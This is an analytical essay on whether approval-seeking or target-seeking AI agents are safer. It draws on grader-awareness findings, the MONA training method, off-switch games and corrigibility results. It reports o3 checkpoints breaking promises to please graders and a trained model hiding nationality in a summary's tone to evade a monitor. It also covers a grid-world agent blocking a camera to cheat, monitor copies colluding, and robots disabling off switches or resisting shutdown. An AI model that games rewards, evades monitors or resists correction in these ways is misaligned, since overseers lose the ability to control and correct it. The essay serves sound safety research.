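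The evidence conflicts most on how much grader awareness matters. Late o3 checkpoints broke instructions and promises to satisfy their grader, while suppressing grader awareness in Claude mainly changed how it presented its work. Opus 4.8 became more candid even as Anthropic was finding signs of grader awareness. When asked to summarize coding work that contained failures, it left out something important only 3.7% of the time, much less often than earlier models. This resembles giving a judge unwelcome information, but an approval-seeker would also do it if it expected candor to earn approval.

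Safety training may explain part of the difference, since the o3 checkpoints had not had any. The tests also differed. OpenAI's put reward in conflict with an instruction, while Anthropic's steering experiment looked at ordinary coding episodes. Results from later Claude models have not settled the question. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about being evaluated significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of findings about graders.

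Anthropic has described a more direct way to investigate the conflict, which is to strengthen a model's grader awareness and see whether the model exploits its tasks more often. It did not run this experiment for Fable 5.

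## Which of the two would be safer to build?

The late o3 checkpoint broke promises to please its grader, which is a reason to prefer target-seekers. But a target-seeker acts on its own beliefs about the target and may stick to them while people try to correct it, whereas an approval-seeker at least has a reason to care what its judge thinks.

### The case against approval-seekers

Højmark and colleagues argue that an approval-seeker would be unreliable in the situations where developers most need to trust it. Most of their case is reasoning about what such an agent would do, and only part of it has experimental support.

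| Claim about approval-seekers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| With no grader present, nothing ties their behavior to what developers want | Mostly argument, with weak support from Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| With a flawed grader, they prefer what looks right to what is right | Late o3 checkpoints broke promises and instructions when they believed the grader rewarded it |
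| Their good scores on safety tests are weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere | Argument, plus selected transcripts in which models choose the answer they expect evaluators to like |
| Alignment training teaches them what is rewarded without changing what they want | Preliminary. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, alignment training generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders |

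For example, an approval-seeking sales assistant that loses approval for flattering the manager in its reports may still flatter the manager in budget memos. The better it can tell which settings developers check, the less each correction spreads to other settings.

The experiments best support the claim about flawed graders, but they used checkpoints without safety training. The claim about absent graders is also weaker than it may sound, because an agent with nobody to please is unpredictable but has no particular reason to do harm. However, Højmark and colleagues add that an extreme approval-seeker might try to seize control of the process that issues its rewards.

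### Choosing what an overseer would approve of

The case for approval-seekers usually concerns agents that someone has designed to seek approval in a particular way. The best-known design is Christiano's approval-directed agent. *Abstract approval-direction* describes it as picking the action $a$ that maximizes $V(a)$, the extent to which the human operator would consider $a$ a good action "upon reflection". A reward maximizer instead picks the action that maximizes the approval it expects to receive from then on:

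$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid a].$$

The rewards in this sum depend on how the action changes the person who issues them. Suppose the sales assistant can either spend its spare time checking figures, which earns an average rating of 0.7 a month, or spend March persuading the manager that optimistic reports are more accurate, which earns nothing that month and 0.95 in each of the next eleven. Over a year, checking figures earns 8.4 and persuasion earns 10.45, so a reward maximizer persuades the manager.

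An approval-directed assistant estimates how the manager would rate each activity after thinking it over. The manager might give 0.8 to checking figures and 0.1 to being talked into optimism, so the assistant checks the figures. Its calculation doesn't include the later ratings.

The result depends on what reflection includes. The manager who wrongly believes that sales rose would prefer the false March report at a glance, but the true one after opening the ledger. If reflection includes opening the ledger, the assistant should write the true report even though it expects a thumbs down. It then uses the manager's actual ratings as evidence about a judgment the manager never made, which is close to what a target-seeker does. Like a target-seeker, it also needs a good evidence model.

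Christiano expects approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent will probably do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it aggressively and hide the problem. An approval-directed agent will also help correct flaws in its own design if the overseer approves of that. The overseer may need to be only a little smarter than the agent, because the overseer judges one action at a time and can correct mistakes as they appear.

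The overseer's understanding also limits what the agent can do. In chess, for example, the agent would pass over a brilliant move that the overseer would still consider a blunder after thinking about it.

The ratings also have to reflect how much worse one action is than another. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it crosses. If the overseer instead rates the detour 0.995 when the bridge would hold, because the detour is only slightly worse than crossing safely, the agent takes the detour.

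A powerful search for highly rated actions could also find one whose description misleads the overseer. Christiano's answer is to keep the overseer smarter than the process that proposes actions, but that will be hard to do when the agent is more capable than any person.

### Training an agent to be short-sighted

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it. Their method strengthens an action at step $i$ only according to

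$$r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. On a causal influence diagram, it has a reason to control the current state and the current approval, and no reason to control later states or rewards.

One of their experiments had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, review invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarized the application for a later decision, while a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary. The decision earned $+1$ if it matched the correct label in the data and $-1$ otherwise.

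The labels were biased on purpose. They matched the applicant's nationality every time, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The model trained with the new method scored about 0.4. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, then reject the loan because of that summary. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the other model's barely moved.

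Both models received the same rewards, but the new method did not pass the reward for the decision back to the summary, so the model trained with it never learned to plant a hint for itself. The monitor did not matter much. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision determined how much approval the summary received. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems useful without seeing how it turns out.

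*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how much the quality of the approval matters. In this small grid world, an agent should push one block into a hole, but it can obstruct a camera with another block and then score twice. In data released by Farquhar and colleagues, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The agent trained with their method and ideal approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned estimate of it. The best of these agents also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

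That agent may have had too little training to cheat, since Heath used at most 3,072 training steps while the original experiment used about a million. So the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as telling a user what they want to hear. The agent can still gain by making its current action look better than it is. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, because it gives up good strategies that people can't foresee, and because developers can still catch most cheating in other ways.

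### Are modest aims safe?

An agent that wants only approval for its current task would gain little from lasting power. Redwood Research gives several reasons to think such an agent would be easier to manage than one with long-term goals, and describes how each could fail.

Developers would probably notice at first if an agent that seeks approval tried to take control of its reward. The agent doesn't care about later tasks, so once it finds a way to do this, it has little reason to wait for a better opportunity. An agent with long-term goals would have more reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed.

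An agent that seeks approval would also be useful for monitoring copies of itself. Suppose a monitor sees another copy doing something forbidden and thinks there is a 5% chance that developers will grade its response. It has a reason to report the copy, because reporting might earn it a reward and staying silent would gain it nothing. A monitor that shared a long-term goal with the copy might instead stay silent to help it succeed.

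Finally, a short task leaves little time to seize power. An agent that gets its reward after writing one program can't gain much from a plan that takes a year.

These protections may not last as agents become more capable and their tasks get longer. If developers treat a whole deployment as one task with a shared reward, taking control could become the best way to secure that reward. The monitor may stop reporting misconduct that is too subtle for developers to confirm, since it would no longer expect a reward. A misbehaving copy could also promise to reward the monitor later for staying silent.

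Noticing the problem may not help if developers respond badly. They could deploy a model they know to be misaligned, train it until the warning signs disappear, or delay and perhaps lose a race with competitors. Training against the warning signs may teach the model to distrust tests or produce an influence-seeker, which would be harder to spot.

Redwood Research suggests that the training method of Farquhar and colleagues could produce agents with even narrower aims, where each action is aimed only at its own reward. Taking over the world in one action would be nearly impossible. But such agents might still find a way to cooperate across many actions, and Redwood Research is not much reassured by arguments that this would be difficult.

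So the argument from modest aims depends mainly on how far ahead the agent looks. Cohen's camera-covering agent also wants only reward, but it is dangerous because it cares about a very long series of rewards.

### When a target-seeker will accept correction

A target-seeker has a different reason to accept correction: the person correcting it may know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this reason is strong enough. A robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a person, $U$. It can act at once and prevent the person from switching it off, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

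A rational person will allow the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$ to the robot, which is at least as much as any other option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot strictly prefers to wait whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth $+10$ if it is good and $-10$ if it is bad. The last column of the table adds a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

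| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is never wrong | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

With a person who is never wrong, the robot always waits, though it gains less by waiting as it becomes more confident. With a fallible person, it waits at 60% confidence but disables the switch at 95%. If it is $p$ confident that the action is good, with $p$ above one half, and the person errs with probability $e$, acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$ and waiting is worth $10(p - e)$. It therefore waits only when

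$$e < 1 - p.$$

In this example, the robot accepts correction only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

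Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's choice depends on the action's real value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random.

Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have little idea which action to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a balance between a robot that resists shutdown and one too inefficient to be useful.

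An approval-seeker in the same position could be very confident and still leave the switch alone if it expected the person to approve of its doing so. It would not have that reason if disabling the switch also put it beyond the reach of anyone's disapproval.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

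Suppose the robot is 60% confident that the action is good, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. Waiting is worth 5. But the robot could disable the switch and study records that give the right answer 99% of the time. If it then acts only when the records favor the action, that plan is worth

$$0.6 \times 0.99 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.01 \times 10 = 5.9.$$

The robot therefore disables the switch, even though it was quite uncertain at first. If the records favor the action, its confidence rises to about 99.3%. If the person then tells it to stop, it treats the instruction as evidence, but the other evidence outweighs it. Its confidence falls only to about 94%, and it goes ahead.

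AI alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has accounted for everything a person could tell it, any remaining uncertainty gives it no further reason to obey. This is harmless if the agent has interpreted its evidence correctly, because the person would benefit from being overruled. But developers want an off switch for cases where the agent has misinterpreted its evidence.

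### When the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives such cases for agents that learn a person's goal from the person's instructions, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In one, the agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the gamble is worth either 2 or $-50$.

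In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes that the gamble is worth $2 + 52\theta$. It then expects either 2 or 54, both better than the safe option, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ can change its mind. The error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases. Even if the person got the highest possible value in every other case, the average would be at most

$$0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6.$$

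Carey then tried several ways of adding a shutdown instruction.

| Shutdown arrangement | What the faulty agent does when the gamble would cost 50 | Best expected value for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | Negative |
| Obedience is hard-coded | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Obedience is hard-coded, but the agent can avoid the place where the instruction works | Avoids it | Negative |
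| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an agent without the error | 0 |
| The same, with a reward equal to what the agent expected from continuing | Shuts down if avoidance costs a little, avoids it if avoidance pays a little | Positive or negative |

The 0.9 comes from the person telling the agent to choose the safe option and then to shut down. 90% of the time, the agent doesn't have the error, so it obeys the first instruction and earns 1. A faulty agent ignores the first instruction but has to obey the second, which gives a value of 0.

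The theorems about value-learning agents assume that the agent's beliefs about the person's goal are correct given its evidence. A sign error makes that assumption false, so these cases don't contradict the theorems. Carey argues that other mistakes, such as bad starting probabilities, can have the same effect, and that developers are unlikely to avoid all of them. The examples don't show how often real systems would contain such errors, but the possible loss was so large that a 5% chance of disaster made this agent not worth using.

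Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small piece of code that people can verify and that the agent has no reason to remove. More recent proposals also separate shutdown from the agent's main goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. It proposes ranking the objectives so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives.

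The proof covers environments in which the agent can permanently replace its later rewards with a number more than twice the ordinary maximum. The temptation to do this matters most to an approval-seeker that plans ahead, so separating shutdown from the main goal could help with either kind of agent.

### What each side has to assume

| Position | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Approval-seekers are too dangerous | They will meet situations where the grader is absent or wrong, and will keep following approval there |
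| Approval-seekers can be safe | They look only a short way ahead, a competent overseer judges each step, and they can't profit from controlling the overseer |
| Target-seekers will accept correction | Their model of the target and the evidence is sound, and they expect the person to know better than they do |
| Target-seekers will resist correction | Developers will make mistakes that the agent can't discover from its evidence |

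A short-sighted approval-seeker with a good overseer seems safer to build than a target-seeker, at least for work the overseer can understand, because developers have more control over the conditions that make it safe. They can choose how many earlier steps each reward reinforces during training and how carefully the overseer judges each step, although they can't be sure what motives the training will produce. To make a target-seeker safe, they would need to know how it interprets evidence about its goal, and nobody can yet read that reliably from a neural network.

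Approval-seekers that arise by accident do not have this advantage. Reinforcement learning on long tasks usually rewards the final result, so it reinforces early steps that help a model get approval later, even if no overseer would have approved of those steps. An approval-seeker trained that way lacks both the short horizon and the step-by-step oversight that Farquhar and colleagues rely on.
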